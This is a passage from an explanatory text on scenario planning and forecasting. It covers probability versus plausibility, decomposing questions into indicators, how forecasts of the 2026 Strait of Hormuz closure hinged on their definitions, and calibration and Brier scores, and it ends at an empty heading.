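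But calling four scenarios "equally likely" gives each a probability of 25%. If the ministry splits *Loose alliance* into two stories, one in which European governments quarrel over command and one in which they quarrel over money, it has five scenarios at 20% each. The chance of an American departure without a Russian threat then rises from 25% to 40% only because one scenario was divided. In 2014, a manager at Britain's National Grid said that the company attached no probabilities to its energy scenarios, then called each of them "equally plausible". *The Scenario Culture* observes that readers could take this to mean that none was more likely than another. Leaving out a future because it is too unlikely is also a judgement about probability.

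Millett adds that managers typically don't treat scenarios equally anyway. In his experience, they favour the one they find most interesting, which tends to reflect the company's culture and hopes, and a probability can force them to consider a likely future they dislike. The leaders of NASA's Johnson Space Center rejected an unwelcome scenario without a low probability to justify doing so. Wack himself used Shell's 30% estimates to show managers how improbable their comfortable assumptions were.

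Planners who assign probabilities can still prepare for unlikely futures. A 10% chance of facing Russia without American help would justify a good deal of spending, because the harm would be so great. Shell's objection is about how busy people behave when they see a low number, and both sides rely on experience to judge that. Jefferson remembers people losing interest in improbable scenarios, while Millett remembers people finding the numbers revealing, and both could be right about the companies they knew.

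### Where the numbers would come from

Shackle contrasted repeatable trials, such as coin tosses, with what he called crucial decisions, which change the circumstances in which people make them, so that nobody faces the same choice again. A government that builds a new weapon, for example, provokes its rivals into building others, and it can't go back and choose again. John Maynard Keynes had made a similar distinction in the 1930s. He wrote that on matters such as the prospect of a European war, there was "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever".

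This objection is hard to answer if a probability has to be a frequency, but it is much weaker if a probability can be a degree of belief. The mathematician Leonard Savage based a theory of decision-making on degrees of belief in the early 1950s. If the ministry's 10% is a degree of belief, the ministry can revise it whenever the evidence changes. Millett thinks the main benefit of assigning probabilities is that people have to explain them. If one officer gives *Europe alone* 10% and another gives it 40%, each has to state their assumptions about Washington and Moscow, which colleagues can then challenge.

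The research organisation Battelle, where Millett worked, used cross-impact analysis to turn such judgements into scenarios by computer. Experts chose up to 24 factors, gave each two to four possible states, and estimated each state's starting probability and its effect on the others. The software used these estimates to raise each probability to 100% or lower it to zero, then sorted the combinations by how often they came up. With 24 factors of two states each, there are nearly 17 million possible combinations, compared with four in a two-by-two grid. But the results still depend on the experts' estimates, and nobody can score a forecast for 2036 until that year, after the ministry has bought its equipment.

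### Potential surprise

Shackle proposed replacing probability with a measure he called potential surprise. It gives a more exact meaning to plausibility, the standard by which most scenario writers judge their stories. A decision-maker asks how surprised she would be by an outcome if she still saw the world as she does today. Zero means the outcome seems perfectly possible, and the top of the scale means it seems impossible.

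Suppose officers seize power in a small country, and an analyst considers who will govern it a year later. She lists three outcomes. A colleague then suggests a fourth, a second coup, which she finds plausible.

| Situation a year after the coup | Potential surprise (0 to 10) | Probability with three outcomes | Probability with four outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officers still rule | 0 | 60% | 48% |
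| Civilians have returned to power | 0 | 35% | 28% |
| A neighbour has occupied the capital | 8 | 5% | 4% |
| A second coup has removed the officers | 0 | not listed | 20% |

The officers can't both be in power and have handed over to civilians, yet neither outcome would surprise her at all. She can't express this the same way with probabilities, because if she read "perfectly possible" as 100%, the first two outcomes would add up to 200%. She has to divide her belief between them instead. When she adds the second coup to the list, she also has to cut the three older probabilities by a fifth, while their surprise scores stay the same.

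The scale suits someone who is deciding which futures to think about, because she can add a new one without changing the scores of the others. But it discards information she may need. She thinks the officers are nearly twice as likely to survive as to give way to civilians, but both outcomes score zero. Heads and tails on a fair coin also both score zero, so two zeros don't show whether she knows the odds exactly or has no idea what they are.

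Shackle's rule for choosing between strategies has the decision-maker identify the gain and the loss from each strategy that most hold her attention, given their size and how surprising they would be, and then compare these pairs. Derbyshire sees a close resemblance to scenario planning, where stories are also built from extreme outcomes. Shackle saw it too, and wrote to Jefferson at Shell of an "essential unity" between their ideas. But the rule leaves out everything between the two extremes, so it can't be used to rank two strategies with the same best and worst cases, even if one of them nearly always turns out better.

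Economists gave Shackle's theory serious attention in the early 1950s and then largely adopted Savage's. Derbyshire partly attributes this to Shackle's reluctance to argue with his opponents. Shackle's theory does not fully settle the dispute in favour of plausibility, although Derbyshire believes it does. Reserving some probability for unlisted futures removes much of the problem shown in the table, and a planner with a limited budget still has to know which of two unsurprising futures should get more of the budget.

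### Testing the words

Scenario planners ask for "plausible" extremes because they expect the word to prompt more extreme answers than "probable" would. Derbyshire and colleagues tested this with 264 native English speakers, recruited online, who all had a degree or an equivalent qualification. Each participant studied diagrams of the forces that could raise or lower monthly Covid deaths in England, which stood at 2,989 in August 2021, and the median British house price, then £264,244. Participants gave a high and a low value for each, about six months ahead for deaths and a year ahead for prices. The researchers asked one group for probable values, another for plausible values and a third for surprising ones. They also varied the complexity of the diagrams, but this had no detectable effect overall.

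The table gives the average gap between the high and low values, taking the simple and complex versions together.

| Word in the question | Covid deaths in a month | House price |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | about 5,100 | about £76,000 |
| Plausible | about 7,400 | about £91,000 |
| Surprising | about 25,000 | about £193,000 |

The result for house prices is clear, with "surprising" producing a range twice as wide as "plausible" did. The result for Covid deaths is much weaker. If the choice of word made no difference, a gap this large in the predicted direction would occur about 3% of the time, and one this large in either direction about 6%. The whole effect also came from the simple diagrams, where the spread of answers suggests that a few enormous guesses raised the average. With complex diagrams, "surprising" gave a slightly narrower range than "plausible", about 10,100 deaths compared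 with 10,700.

"Plausible" produced nearly the same results as "probable", with a somewhat wider range for house prices and no reliable difference for deaths. Derbyshire and colleagues conclude that people understand the two words similarly, but their questionnaire only partly supports this. Participants who had worked with "surprising" grouped the marks of probability and plausibility together, while those who had worked with "plausible" or "probable" mostly separated them.

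If the finding holds up, planners who avoid numbers by asking for plausible futures may get little more than a vague version of the probable ones. Asking for surprising futures instead would be easy. But the participants were not experts, and they worked alone for about 20 minutes, whereas a scenario team may argue for days. The experiment also measured how wide the ranges were, not whether they were better. A range of zero to ten million deaths, for example, would almost always include the true number but would be too wide to be useful.

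### The dispute over climate scenarios

Climate scientists have also argued over whether to give scenarios probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, needed projections of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. The *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, published in 2000, offered 40 scenarios based on four storylines. Its writers agreed that there could be no best guess, and they chose an even number of storylines partly so that none would look like the central case. They assigned no probabilities, but they excluded outlying "surprise" and "disaster" scenarios, which is hard to do without some view of what is likely.

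The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (*Nature*, May 2001) and called for an assessment of how likely the warming was. According to the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), he reasoned that decision-makers would assign probabilities anyway, and would do it worse than experts who knew how to control for common biases. He also remarked that it is useless to tell a government that a meteorite could destroy the Earth without saying how likely that is.

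Two of the scientists behind the scenarios, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), replied in July in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not "try to guess which is likeliest to occur". Nakicenovic developed the case three years later with Robert Lempert of RAND and others in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004). They accepted probabilities for some physical quantities, such as how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, because researchers can compare their models with temperature records going back to 1856. They found probabilities much less convincing for population, technology and economic growth, since the 21st century may differ from the 20th as much as the 20th did from the 19th. They also warned that politicians would believe whichever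 experts' numbers suited their own values. They preferred to start with the available policies and look for those that do acceptably well across many futures, an approach known as robust planning.

Schneider's prediction about users came true almost at once, when the climate scientists Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper in 2001 treated a set of emissions scenarios without probabilities as equally likely. Ho, Budescu and colleagues later checked this assumption against expert opinion in *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely* (2019). In three studies, they asked specialists how much more likely one range of emissions in 2100 was than another, and used the answers to estimate each person's probability distribution. Most specialists did not spread their probability evenly. Under the assumption of no major new climate policy, only three of 66 had a median within the range of one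 widely used high-emission pathway (104 to 115 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year), and none had a higher median.

The same data support Grubler and Nakicenovic. In the largest study, the middle half of the experts' medians spanned 37 billion tonnes, around a central value of 54 billion. Six computer models gave markedly higher emissions than the experts. Some specialists refused to take part because they thought it wrong to give scenarios probabilities, so the results describe only those who were willing. On this evidence, treating scenarios as equally likely misrepresents what most experts believe, and so would a single agreed distribution.

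Emissions also depend on what governments do after reading the scenarios. To deal with this, Ho and colleagues asked some of their experts to judge the same ranges twice, once under existing policies and once assuming that countries carried out the 2015 Paris Agreement. In one group, 16 of 18 experts gave lower medians for the second case. Stating the policy first spares the experts from guessing what governments will choose, the part of the problem where their estimates have the least support.

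Researchers still disagree about whether scenarios should be given probabilities. Lawrence (2020), in *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis*, rejected probabilities as a basis for assessing climate risk. Rebonato (2024), in *Investor climate scenarios need to be probability-aware*, argued that investors can't use climate scenarios without them.

### Conditions for combining the two

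Millett would give scenarios probabilities when an organisation has enough time and money for the extra research, when the team is comfortable with probabilities that express judgement and change with the news, when people in the organisation value numbers and distrust purely verbal reasoning, and when its managers understand the uses and limits of the numbers. Otherwise, he would leave the scenarios without probabilities, as Shell did. His conditions are sensible, but they all concern the people who will use the numbers, so a ministry could meet them all and still have no good grounds for putting *Europe alone* at 10% instead of 2%.

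Rafael Ramirez and Cynthia Selin also think that culture explains much of the dispute. Derbyshire summarises their account as a clash between people who prefer words and people who prefer numbers. The two camps also disagree about whether anyone can come close to predicting the future, and about whether scenario planning is an art or a science. Ramirez and Selin would let planners combine plausibility and probability in ways that suit the task, rather than make them choose one. The ministry, for instance, could ask only whether each step is plausible while it writes *Europe alone*, then estimate a probability for the broad class of futures that the story illustrates. Ramirez and Selin offer their proposal tentatively, as an argument about method that others have yet to test.

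## Breaking a question into drivers, indicators and conditional questions

A ministry that can't decide whether to give *Europe alone* a probability of 10% or 2% can start with a smaller question, such as whether Congress will cut the budget for European bases next year. That is easier to judge than the state of European security in 2036, and the ministry will learn the answer while it can still change its plans. Forecasters call this approach decomposition. They break a large question into parts, estimate each part, and combine the estimates.

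### From a vague question to a resolvable one

Yarbrough (2026), a US Army strategist, asks what the security relationship between the United States and Europe will be in ten years, a question much like the ministry's. He chooses two drivers, American influence in Europe and European unity, and crosses them to get four futures, from "Golden Anchor", where both are strong, to "Lost at Sea", where both are weak. He then asks which future each of several US policies would make more likely. But he names no events that would show which way either driver was moving, so a reader in 2028 would have trouble telling which future was approaching.

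The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022) describes a procedure for breaking an issue down into questions with definite answers. Cultivate Labs, a crowd-forecasting company, developed the procedure from techniques that US intelligence analysts use. The initiative presents it as a way to combine scenario planning with probabilistic forecasting, as Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock had proposed. The table applies the procedure's levels to the border dispute between countries A and B.

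| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Strategic question | How dangerous is A to B over the next few years? |
| Driver | A's readiness to attack |
| Sub-driver | Preparation of A's ground forces near the border |
| Signal (indicator) | A moves field hospitals close to the border |
| Forecast question | Will commercial satellite images published by 31 March show at least three new field hospitals within 50 km of the border? |

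A full decomposition would have several drivers, such as B's alliances and how firmly A's government holds power, each with its own indicators. Only the questions at the lowest level have answers that everyone can check.

Once forecasters have answered the questions, the initiative's staff combine the forecasts into a dashboard, a report or an index, a step they call recomposition. Managers, data analysts and subject experts judge how the pieces fit together. That may be enough for a general picture, but if the index rises from 40 to 55, B's government still needs conditional probabilities to work out how likely an invasion is.

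### Updating on an indicator

Suppose B's analysts give A a 10% chance of invading by 30 June. (This is lower than the 30% chance of war in the earlier example because the deadline is nearer and a war can start without an invasion.) Based on past crises, they believe field hospitals appear near the border before 80% of invasions and in 20% of crises that end without an invasion. Satellite images then show field hospitals near the border.

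A 10% probability corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the indicator appears before an invasion than without one:

1:9 × (80% ÷ 20%) = 4:9, or 4 ÷ 13 ≈ 31%.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 100 such crises, 10 end in invasion, and hospitals appear in 8 of those 10. Hospitals also appear in 18 of the 90 that end peacefully. Hospitals therefore appear in 26 crises, and 8 of those, or about 31%, end in invasion. Of the 74 crises without hospitals, 2 end in invasion, so the probability falls to 2.7% if no hospitals appear.

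These figures have to fit together. The law of total probability states that the chance of an event is the average of its chances in each possible case, weighted by how likely each case is. Here

0.26 × 30.8% + 0.74 × 2.7% = 8% + 2% = 10%.

Analysts can use this to check that their forecasts are consistent. If they put the chance of invasion at 10% today, 40% with hospitals and 10% without them, the weighted average of the two conditional forecasts is almost 18%, which contradicts the 10% forecast for today. They have to revise at least one of their numbers.

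An indicator that is equally likely under every outcome provides no information. If A holds a spring military exercise in 95% of years, whether or not it is about to invade, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 9, even if footage of the tanks alarms B's public. For the same reason, analysts who study only past invasions can go badly wrong, because they learn that hospitals preceded most invasions but not how often hospitals appeared in crises that ended peacefully. If the true figure is 40% instead of 20%, the odds become 2 to 9 and the probability is only 18%.

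A's government can also change the ratio. If it knows that B watches for field hospitals, it may send some as a bluff, or hide them before a real attack. Figures from past crises then overstate how much the indicator reveals.

Analysts who use several indicators risk counting the same news twice. Suppose fuel depots have the same record as hospitals, 80% and 20%. If the two appear independently of each other given A's intentions, seeing both raises the odds to 16 to 9, or 64%. If A's army always moves them together, seeing the depots adds no information and the probability stays at 31%.

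### Which questions deserve attention

B's analysts can't watch everything, so they need to know which answers would teach them most. Value of information measures how much less uncertain they can expect to be once they have the answer. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, measure uncertainty with entropy, which is highest, at 1 bit, when a probability is 50%, and zero when it is 0% or 100%:

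H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

If p is the present probability of invasion, q the chance that the answer is yes, and p₁ and p₀ the probabilities of invasion after a yes and after a no, the value of the question is

VOI = H(p) − q × H(p₁) − (1 − q) × H(p₀).

The table compares three questions that B's analysts could ask about the period up to 31 March.

| Question | Chance of yes | Invasion if yes | Invasion if no | Value in bits |
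|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will field hospitals appear near the border? | 26% | 31% | 2.7% | 0.105 |
| Will A order a general mobilisation? | 2% | 80% | 8.6% | 0.041 |
| Will A hold its annual exercise? | 95% | 10% | 10% | 0 |

A mobilisation order would be much more alarming than field hospitals. But it is so unlikely to come by March that the analysts should expect to learn less than half as much from asking about it as from asking about field hospitals.

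Entropy doesn't measure whether an answer would change what B's government does. Suppose calling up its reserves costs $1 billion and would prevent $5 billion of losses if A invaded. The call-up is worthwhile if the chance of invasion is above 20%, so the government would wait at 10% and act at 31%. The question about hospitals could therefore change its decision. If a call-up prevented only $2.5 billion of losses, the threshold would be 40%, and the government would wait whether or not hospitals appeared. The question about mobilisation would then be more useful, because a yes would raise the chance to 80%. *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) explains that an analyst could in principle calculate the expected benefit of learning each variable's exact value and investigate the one with the highest, but that this requires a lot of computation when there are many variables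 and a long series of decisions.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* tests a way to generate forecasting questions, in which experts draw simplified networks of events and give each event a probability that depends on the ones before it. The test concerned whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Researchers interviewed 21 AI specialists and three highly skilled generalist forecasters, and drew 75 questions from the interviews. Eight superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, then estimated how much each answer would change their minds. By their estimates, the average tree question due for an answer in 2030 was nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

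The difference is large, but it comes from eight people's expectations of how they would react. It doesn't show that the questions point towards the right answer about 2100, and nobody can check that for decades.

Questions chosen this way can also help people find out why they disagree. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people worked together to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their views most. One group had put the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, the other at 0.12%. A shared list of questions can still hide part of a disagreement, because people break up the same problem in different ways. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests that forecasters try putting their own probabilities into someone else's structure, to separate disagreements over probabilities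 from those over what matters.

Dai and colleagues used changes in betting prices, rather than people's expectations, to test how well AI models choose questions. Eight models each wrote one question for each of 293 events being bet on at Polymarket, and each question was meant to have an answer within a set 30-day period. The researchers compared the average price in the 24 hours before the answer became known with the average in the 24 hours after. Nobody can see how the price would have moved if the answer had been different, so they averaged over many questions. The three best models, since overtaken by newer ones, only narrowly beat a baseline that used random moments, and the weaker models' scores were statistically indistinguishable from it.

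The low scores may partly reflect the method. If traders anticipate an answer, the price will move before the 24-hour window opens, and a useful question will look worthless. Still, the result suggests that it is hard to predict which events will change people's minds.

### How errors build up

In June 2026, when war between Iran and a US–Israeli coalition had nearly emptied the Strait of Hormuz of ships, FutureSearch (2026) estimated a 28% chance that traffic would recover before September. It defined recovery as a seven-day average of more than 60 ships a day. It reasoned through the sequence of steps required: governments had to reach a deal, crews had to clear mines (about 30 days), insurers had to regain confidence, and a backlog of about 1,500 stranded vessels had to clear.

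The chain rule gives the probability of such a sequence:

P(all steps) = P(deal) × P(mines cleared, given a deal) × P(insurers return, given a deal and cleared mines) × …

Suppose a forecaster gives each of five steps an 80% chance. The chance of completing all five is 0.8⁵, or 33%. At 90% per step, it is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Few people can reliably tell an 80% step from a 90% one, yet the difference nearly doubles the answer. Adding steps can make a forecast look more rigorous while giving small errors more chances to compound.

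Each probability after the first has to assume that the earlier steps succeeded. Forecasters who forget this usually treat the steps as independent, when they often share a cause. Suppose there is an even chance that both governments truly want the strait open. If they do, each step has a 98% chance, and if they don't, each has a 62% chance. Taken alone, every step then has an 80% chance, as before. But the chance of completing all five is

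0.5 × 0.98⁵ + 0.5 × 0.62⁵ ≈ 0.45 + 0.05 = 50%,

which is well above 33%. After four successes, the governments are probably serious, so the fifth step is more likely to succeed than it looked at the start.

A chain also covers only one route to the outcome, and omitting another can change the estimate substantially. Universal Asset Owners' *A signed deal reopened Hormuz to 27 ships a day* (2026), an August issue of a commercial newsletter, simulated the strait week by week as it moved between conflict, truce and settlement. The simulation gave a lasting partial recovery only a 4% chance because it did not allow shipowners to return gradually without a political change. Such a return is roughly what happened in the Red Sea, where traffic through the Suez Canal settled at about 55% of its earlier level. The writers noticed the omission, combined the simulation with historical cases and expert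 opinion, and published 30%. The correction was sensible, but most of the published figure came from outside the simulation.

Running the same simulation more times reduces its sampling error, but not the uncertainty in its assumptions. After 50,000 runs, it gave a 28% chance that average traffic would reach 60 ships a day by the end of 2027. The sampling error on that figure is only about 0.2 percentage points, but the answer ranged from 13% to 50% when the writers varied their assumptions. They had to guess three of the five rates at which the strait could change from one state to another, because nobody had yet observed those changes.

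They also listed 18 pieces of evidence and gave each an effect in percentage points. They subtracted 6 points because an agreement between the United States and Iran had expired without a successor, and another 3 because the shipping publication Lloyd's List judged that diplomacy had collapsed. These two items are largely the same news, so the writers were wise not to add up the list to get their forecast.

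Long chains tend to push an estimate down, since every added step multiplies it by a number below one, while splitting an outcome into many separate routes tends to push it up. Forecasters can guard against both by also estimating the overall question directly. If the direct estimate is 30% and the chain gives 8%, they have left out a route, treated related steps as independent, or failed to think through the obstacles when estimating directly.

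### Whether decomposition improves estimates

Much of the experimental evidence on decomposition concerns quantities. *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) compared people who estimated a number directly with people who estimated its components and multiplied them. Decomposition improved accuracy when the number was extreme and people were very unsure of it. Otherwise it often made the estimates worse. A plausible reason is that people with no idea of the total may still know something about the parts, whereas people who already have a good idea of the total add errors by guessing at the parts.

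Wars resemble the cases in which decomposition helped, because they are rare and people have little sense of how likely they are. But a probability is harder to break into parts than a quantity. People who estimate a country's annual petrol use can multiply the number of cars by the average amount of petrol each burns in a year, and the formula is correct by definition. There is no such formula for the chance of an invasion, so forecasters can get the structure wrong as well as the numbers.

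Dai and colleagues provide evidence closer to forecasting. On average, questions from the models with higher value-of-information scores helped other forecasters predict the final outcomes. This supports choosing sub-questions carefully, but the study did not compare a full decomposition like the RAND Forecasting Initiative's with a direct answer from equally skilled forecasters. On this evidence, decomposition is most useful for finding out what a forecast depends on and what to watch next, and there is a weaker case for trusting the number it produces over a direct estimate.

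### What counted as closing the Strait of Hormuz

When a question is broken into smaller ones, the smallest questions have to mean the same thing to everyone who answers them. Forecasts about the Strait of Hormuz, which carried about a fifth of the world's traded oil, show how hard this can be. Most of the forecasting platforms relied on PortWatch, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) service that counts ships from their transponder signals.

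In *Before 5 November 2024, will daily transit calls* (2024), Good Judgment Open asked whether fewer than 25 ships a day would pass on two consecutive days. When the question opened, the lowest count on record was 13, on 12 May 2022, between days with 107 and 92. The IMF later revised the 13 to 109. Anyone who took the original count as proof that traffic could suddenly collapse was relying on a data error, and requiring two consecutive days protected the question from a similar error. The crowd's final forecast was 4%, and the question closed "No".

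Other forecasters also thought a closure unlikely. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 2% probability to ADQ's (2025) question, *Will the Strait of Hormuz be closed before 2026?*, and the strait stayed open that year. Metaculus' *What will be the lowest number of oil tankers* avoided defining closure by asking for the lowest daily count between mid-June and September 2025. The crowd's estimate was 25.9, and the actual figure was 27.

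Good Judgment Open had also asked about a wider conflict. *Before 27 December 2025, will Iran's national military forces attempt to execute* (2025) opened in June 2025, after Iran had fired missiles at a US base in Qatar, and covered attempted Iranian strikes on any of six Gulf states. Missiles shot down on the way would count, but cyberattacks, attacks by allied militias such as the Houthis, and strikes on three disputed islands would not. The crowd's final forecast was 6%, and the question closed "No" on 27 December. The United States and Israel attacked Iran nine weeks later. The "No" was correct for the six months the question covered, but it did not rule out a conflict the following spring.

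On 4 March 2026 Iran declared the Strait of Hormuz closed. The table compares four questions about what followed. The Polymarket prices come from Armani's *How Polymarket Priced the 2026 Iran/Hormuz Crisis* (2026) and Econbrowser's *Strait of Hormuz De Facto Closure* (2026).

| Question | What counted | Crowd's probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Open: closure during 2026 | Fewer than 15 tankers a day on two consecutive days | 56%, up from about 21% a month earlier | Traffic met the condition in March |
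| Polymarket: closure by 31 March | An 80% fall in the seven-day average, caused directly by Iran, or agreed reports of a halt | 23% on 27 February; 97% on 6 March | Yes |
| Polymarket: normal traffic by 31 May | A seven-day average of at least 60 ships a day | 77% on 17 April; 8% on 14 May | No |
| Metaculus: normal traffic before September | Normal traffic "on any day" | 68% in mid-June | Yes |

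Good Judgment Open's *In 2026, will tanker ship daily transit calls* (2026) fixed its threshold at the start, on 2 January. PortWatch's counts averaged fewer than four ships of any kind a day from 8 March, so the crowd evidently reached 56% before the collapse appeared in those counts. That forecast is not directly comparable with Polymarket's 23%, because the Good Judgment Open question covered the whole year and counted only tankers.

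Polymarket's traders started with a less precise question, which was whether Iran would halt or "severely restrict" traffic, with no threshold specified. On 1 March, the day after the war began, Polymarket defined a severe restriction as a fall of at least 80% from the seven-day average 30 days earlier, caused directly by Iranian actions. Adler (2026), in *Let Me Get This Strait*, compared this to defining the penalties in the second quarter of a football game. He asked whether a closure would count if insurers cancelled their policies and ships stayed away before Iran had fired a shot. Adler leads the team that writes questions for Good Judgment, so he has a professional interest in the comparison, but his objection is sound. Traders had set the 23% price on 27 February, before the event was defined. Struct's *Will Iran close the Strait of Hormuz by March 31* lists 12,821 traders and $83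 million in trading on the contract, and Orrery's *Will Iran close the Strait of Hormuz by March 31?* records that it settled "Yes".

The new rule also responded slowly to changes in traffic because it used a seven-day average. If traffic dropped overnight from 75 ships a day to 3, the average would take six days to fall by 80%. A contract that expired on the fifth day would have settled "No" on the count, even though the strait was almost empty.

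Comparing traffic with its level 30 days earlier can miss a long closure, because the earlier traffic was already reduced. EconoFact's *Has the number of trading ships officially crossing the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports 12 ships a day in the week of 12 April, compared with three before a ceasefire on 8 April and 103 before the war. Traffic was about four times its mid-March level but still 88% below its prewar level, so a new closure contract with the same formula could not have settled "Yes" on that count. For this reason, Straits' *How many ships passed through the Strait of Hormuz today?* (2026) compares each day with a fixed year that ended the day before the war.

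"Normal" was no easier to define than "closed". Kalshi's *When will traffic at the Strait of Hormuz return to normal?* (2026) required a seven-day average above 60, about 80% of PortWatch's average for 2025. Manifold's *Strait of Hormuz traffic returns to normal by April 30?* required more than 153 ships a day for a week, which it took to be the full prewar level. A recovery to 85% of earlier traffic would have counted as normal on Kalshi but not on Manifold. Struct's *Strait of Hormuz traffic returns to normal by end of June?* describes a Polymarket rule under which a published figure that met the threshold would still count even if the IMF later revised it, so an error like the one for May 2022, but in the other direction, could have settled the contract.

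Traders also seem to have confused an announcement with its effect. On 17 April Iran declared the strait "fully open", and the price of a contract on traffic returning to normal by 31 May rose to 77%. Within a month it had fallen to 8%. The contract's outcome depended on the number of ships, and only 44 days remained when Iran made the announcement. FutureSearch later estimated that clearing the mines would take about 30 days, with further delay from insurers and the backlog. A forecaster who had written out those steps would have had good reason to bet against a quick recovery.

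The sharpest contrast came in mid-June, when Metaculus' *Will shipping traffic through the Strait of Hormuz return to normal* stood at 68%, days after FutureSearch had given 28% to an average above 60 by the same deadline. News of a US–Iranian agreement came between the two forecasts and probably explains some of the gap. But the outcomes differed too. Metaculus resolved its question "Yes", while PortWatch's seven-day average peaked at 26.71 during the truce and had fallen below four by mid-August. Polymarket's contract for 31 August stood at 2% shortly before it expired, according to Orrery's *Strait of Hormuz traffic returns to normal by...?* The platforms must have been counting different things, so quoting a probability for "normal traffic" without its definition would have misled the reader.

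Even a precisely defined count of crossings depends on which ships the source can detect, and many ships switched off their transponders during the war. Between 10 and 16 August, Lloyd's List counted 73 crossings and PortWatch 25, according to Universal Asset Owners. Whether traffic was recovering also depended on which ships the question counted. In late November, gCaptain's *Hormuz Tanker Traffic Rises This Month Even as Attacks Increase* (2026) reported growing tanker traffic, using data from the analytics company Vortexa. A week later, EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026) reported a decline among ships with their transponders on.

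## Calibration, and how accurate geopolitical probabilities have been

Once a question has exact terms and a deadline, anyone can compare the forecasts with what happened. One comparison proves little, but hundreds can show how far to trust a forecaster's probabilities.

### Calibration and resolution

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the events she gives 70% happen, about 10% of those she gives 10%, and so on. To be useful, she also needs resolution, or discrimination, which is how well her probabilities separate the events that happen from those that don't.

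Suppose 20 of 100 border crises led to war. Troops massed at the border in 20 of the 100 crises, and 12 of those led to war, compared with 8 of the other 80. The table shows how four forecasters would score.

| Forecaster | Troops massed (20 crises) | No troops massed (80 crises) | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always quotes the base rate | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.160 |
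| Weighs the troops correctly | 60% | 10% | 0 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| Overreacts to the troops | 90% | 10% | 0.018 | 0.040 | 0.138 |
| Is always certain | 100% | 0% | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.160 |

A forecaster who always quotes the base rate is perfectly calibrated but gives a government almost no help in deciding which crises need its attention.

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. It reflects both qualities, because it equals

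base rate × (1 − base rate) − resolution + calibration error.

Calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often those events happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the base rate. The three forecasters who looked at the troops had the same resolution, but the one who was always certain had a calibration error as large as her resolution, and the two cancelled out in her score (0.16 − 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.16).

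The base-rate term depends only on the questions, so scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare. If only 2 crises in 100 led to war, someone who gave every crisis a 2% chance of war would score about 0.02 without being able to tell one crisis from another.

### Why honesty earns the best score

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters expect the best score when they report what they believe. Suppose someone believes the probability is p but states q. Her expected score is

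p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

She can't do anything about p(1 − p), and the other term is zero only when q equals p.

Now suppose she gives 90% to a group of statements, and 57% of them prove true. Her average score is

0.57 × (1 − 0.90)² + 0.43 × 0.90² = 0.0057 + 0.3483 = 0.354.

If she had said 57%, she would have scored 0.57 × 0.43 = 0.245. Even a forecast of 50%, which expresses no view either way, would have scored 0.25, much better than her actual forecast did.

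The squaring is needed to reward forecasters for reporting what they believe. If the score were just the size of the gap, someone who believed 57% would expect a score of 0.49 for saying so and a better score, 0.43, for saying 100%, so she would do best by exaggerating.

### Overconfidence among national security officials

The figures of 90% and 57% come from *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, in which the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman analysed 63,130 assessments by 1,894 national security officials. The officials, nearly three-quarters of them serving military personnel and the rest civilians, came from more than forty NATO allies and partners and were studying at four military colleges. Between 2015 and 2023 they took surveys of 30 to 40 questions, such as how likely it was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

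The officials were very overconfident. Statements they rated 80% likely were true 55% of the time, and statements they rated 95% likely were true 62% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their verbal estimates were little better, since 32% of the statements they called "almost certain" were false. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.25 they would have earned by answering 50% to everything. About two-thirds of the officials scored worse than 0.25, and 16% scored worse than the expected result of choosing numbers at random.

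Yet the statements they rated as more likely were more often true, so they did know something. Like the forecaster in the table who is always certain, they were so overconfident that they cancelled out the benefit of that knowledge. Friedman calculates that 96% of them would have scored better if they had been less certain of every answer.

He also tested a way to reduce overconfidence. Before the survey, a random group of officials read a short text showing how overconfident earlier officials had been and how almost all of them would have done better with more caution. The group spent two minutes on the text on average and scored 0.274, compared with 0.291 for officials who had not seen it. About nine-tenths of the improvement came from being less certain. That is a good result for two minutes of reading, but the group still did worse than if they had answered 50% to every question. Each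 official took only one survey, so the study can't show whether the effect lasts.

The study measures quick intuitions, and officials put less effort into a survey than into a real decision. Most questions were about present facts, and only about 2,500 answers were forecasts. Overconfidence was worse in the forecasts, although Friedman notes that those questions may have been harder. The choice of statements also matters, because a survey full of claims that sound true but aren't would make anyone look overconfident. Friedman found much the same pattern in almost any subset of the questions. He also asked opposite versions of the same question and found that officials generally tended to believe whatever claim the question contained.

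### Underconfidence among Canadian analysts

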